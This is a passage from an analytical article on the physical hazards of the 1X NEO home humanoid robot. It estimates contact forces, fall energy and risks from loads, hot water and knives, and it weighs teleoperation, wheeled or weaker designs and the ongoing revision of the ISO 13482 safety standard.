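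The hands are more encouraging, at least in the older version. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO in autumn 2025, it couldn't crack a walnut. Notebookcheck's *Humanoid home robot tested* suggests that 1X deliberately favoured finesse over strength. In July 2026 1X introduced new hands that can press with up to 45 N at a fingertip. One finger stays below every force limit in the specification, but four pressing together could reach 180 N, above the 140 N limit for squeezing a hand. The new fingers can feel pressure and slipping, so the robot can adjust its grip. The Next Web's *Home robots already walk* (2026) notes that lifting a wet glass takes restraint as well as precision. The new hands are stronger than the old ones, so their safety depends more on that restraint, which is a protective function.

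NEO's weight alone can make its feet dangerous. A walking NEO puts its whole weight on one foot at a time, so its foot would press on a baby's hand underneath with 294 N, twice the specification's limit for an adult's hand. 1X has covered the joints to stop them from pinching fingers, but the covers don't reduce the force of a footstep.

### Loads, kettles and knives

A full 25 kg load brings NEO's mass to 55 kg and raises the force of a bump into a person's chest at 1.4 m/s from 920 N to about 1,070 N. If NEO is carrying a wooden crate and the crate hits the person first, the padding no longer helps. If NEO drops the load from 1 m, the load releases 245 J, almost exactly as much as the robot itself would release by falling over. A NEO that falls while carrying its full load at chest height therefore releases about as much energy as a 60 kg humanoid, and its low mass no longer gives it an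 advantage.

1X's article about NEO's hands shows the robot pouring tea from a kettle. A litre of water at 95 °C releases about 250,000 J as it cools to skin temperature, more than 8,000 times the kinetic energy of the walking robot. A robot of any mass could spill the water, and although only a small part of that heat would reach a person, it would be enough to cause a severe scald.

NEO's wrist can produce 17.75 N·m, so it could push a knife with about 89 N at its tip, 20 cm from the joint. A sharp kitchen knife needs only a few tens of newtons to pierce skin.

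1X addresses these hazards by restricting what NEO does. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech-language article from November 2026, reports that 1X will block cooking completely at first. Owners can also mark rooms that NEO must not enter, such as a bedroom or bathroom. Keeping NEO out of a room prevents it from hurting anyone there, but also from cleaning the room.

The limits of the cooking ban are hard to define. 1X advertises putting away dishes as one of NEO's chores, and most dishwashers contain sharp knives. Someone may also leave a hot pan on the worktop that NEO is supposed to wipe. In both cases, safety depends on recognising the object, as it does with the Roborock vacuum's arm.

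### The body, the software and the remote operator

NEO's body alone seems to protect an adult well enough in a slow bump. Above roughly 0.4 to 0.65 m/s, depending on the padding, software has to slow the robot before contact. 1X (2026) says that NEO's onboard Nvidia computer runs AI for "safety-critical functions". Running the AI onboard is better than relying on an internet connection, but a protective function that depends on a neural network is difficult to certify.

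The third protection is a human operator. For chores that NEO hasn't learned, the owner can schedule a session with a 1X employee in the United States, called an expert, who steers the robot with a VR headset. During Stern's test, an operator controlled everything NEO did. The robot took 67 seconds to fetch a bottle of water, and SMARTmania reports that it almost fell while closing the dishwasher.

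A remote operator is good at noticing that a pan is hot or that a child is about to run past, but has a harder time reacting quickly. If the video takes 0.2 seconds to arrive and the operator needs 0.3 seconds to respond, a robot walking at 1.4 m/s covers 0.7 m before it can react. NEO's cameras are in its head, so a laundry basket in its arms can hide a toddler at its feet. The connection can also fail. SlashGear mentions a Tesla robot that collapsed on camera in December 2025, apparently after its remote operator disconnected. NEO therefore has to keep its balance on its own, even when an operator is steering it.

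Owners can steer NEO from anywhere in the world with a phone and a VR headset, so the robot accepts movement commands over the internet, as the hacked Ecovacs vacuums did. How hard an intruder could make NEO hit someone depends on whether the robot enforces its speed limits in a part of the system that remote users can't reach. 1X has not explained publicly whether it does.

Hardly any independent evidence exists to settle these questions. 1X's product page lists no measured contact forces and no safety certificate. The factory in Hayward, California, started full-scale production in April 2026, but the first robots went to 1X's own laboratory and to internal home tests. In October, Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* described the delivery dates as company plans and found no evidence of widespread use in homes. In November, SMARTmania still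 wrote about the first owners in the future tense. There seem to be no reports of injuries or near misses in customers' homes. OECD's *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes* (2025) records that NEO had caused no actual harm, but it was published at the launch, before any customer had one.

### Smaller robots, wheels and weak arms

A maker could reduce the energy of a fall further by building a smaller humanoid. If NEO were scaled down to 1.3 m, the height of the Unitree G1, it would weigh about 14 kg and release about 90 J, roughly a third as much as it does now. The G1 itself weighs 35 kg, so a short humanoid isn't necessarily light. The smaller NEO would also carry less than half as much, and its highest reach would drop from about 2.1 m to 1.6 m. It could load a dishwasher and pick up toys, but it would need a stool to use most kitchen cupboards.

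A wheeled base removes most of the danger of falling, which makes the off switch safe to use again. The base doesn't have to be very heavy. A robot whose centre of mass is 25 cm behind its wheels needs a mass of at least 22 kg to balance an 8 kg load held 0.7 m in front of them. A practical design should be well above that minimum, especially if the robot brakes hard.

The drawback of wheels is that the robot can't use ordinary stairs, so it serves one floor of a house, and thresholds and loose cables can stop it. It can still hurt people by driving into them. In the two-mass model, a 100 kg wheeled robot moving at 1 m/s would hit a standing adult's shin with about 1,600 N, against a limit of 260 N. Researchers who ran a service robot into crash-test dummies at 3.1 m/s, half of NEO's top speed, estimated a 50% risk of serious chest injury for a child. They also found that the resulting fall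 could cause a severe head injury in a child or an adult.

The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) combines wheels with tendons in AIR, a factory robot it introduced in November. Its motors and gearboxes sit in the torso, so the arms have almost no mass and give way on contact. The company says that safety comes from how the robot is built, "not from software holding it back". It designed AIR under ISO/TS 15066 but does not plan to obtain the European CE marking until 2027. It chose wheels because factory floors are flat, which is less true of homes.

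Weak arms are the most direct protection against squeezing. If an arm must never press on a face with more than 65 N, even downwards, and its own weight adds 20 N, its motors can supply only 45 N. Lifting the arm itself would use 20 N of that, leaving 25 N, enough to lift about 2.5 kg. That covers laundry, most dishes and a full kettle, but not a heavy pot or a bag of groceries. If a spring carried the arm's weight, the limit would rise to 6.6 kg, not far below NEO's 8 kg. This looks like the least limiting of the three compromises, since few household chores need more strength. A weak arm can still injure someone with a knife or hot tea, though.

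### The revision of ISO 13482

A home robot like NEO falls under ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots. ISO (2014) defines three types, including the "mobile servant robot". The 2014 edition is still in force, although ISO marked it for revision in July 2021.

In May 2026, when the revision was close to final approval, Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, criticised it in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). According to the interview, the new text covers hazards, risk assessment and ways of using the robot but sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement. Lee's own objection is narrower. He accepts that the standard and its guidance recognise hazards without contact, such as unpredictable movement and wrong decisions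 by the robot, but objects that they contain no binding requirements for hazards that arise from how people and robots react to each other.

In 2020 ISO published a technical report with safety tests for personal care robots. The manufacturer decides which tests to run and with what parameters, based on its own risk assessment, and it may use other tests instead. Two makers could therefore follow the same guidance and measure quite different things. A bigger gap is that the report sets no pass mark. The committee would have had trouble setting one for children or frail people, because nobody has measured contact limits for them.

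Lee also rejects the idea that makers should define the operating envelope more tightly. He argues that a robot that is safe only in standardised rooms with healthy adults isn't really a domestic humanoid, because children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal in a home. He is right about the people, whom a maker can't exclude, but he seems too pessimistic about tasks. A ban on cooking makes NEO less useful, though it still leaves laundry, tidying and watering plants.

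His example of a neglected group is older adults, who are often the intended users of care robots. He says the working groups don't represent them systematically, so the standard takes little account of how they move. This matters for a robot as light as NEO. Someone who feels unsteady may grab a robot of adult height because it looks solid. A pull of about 30 N at shoulder height is enough to make an upright NEO take a step, and a 70 kg person losing their balance pulls much harder than that, so the robot would probably fall with them. A test that measured only the force the robot exerts on people would miss this accident, which a heavier robot might have prevented.
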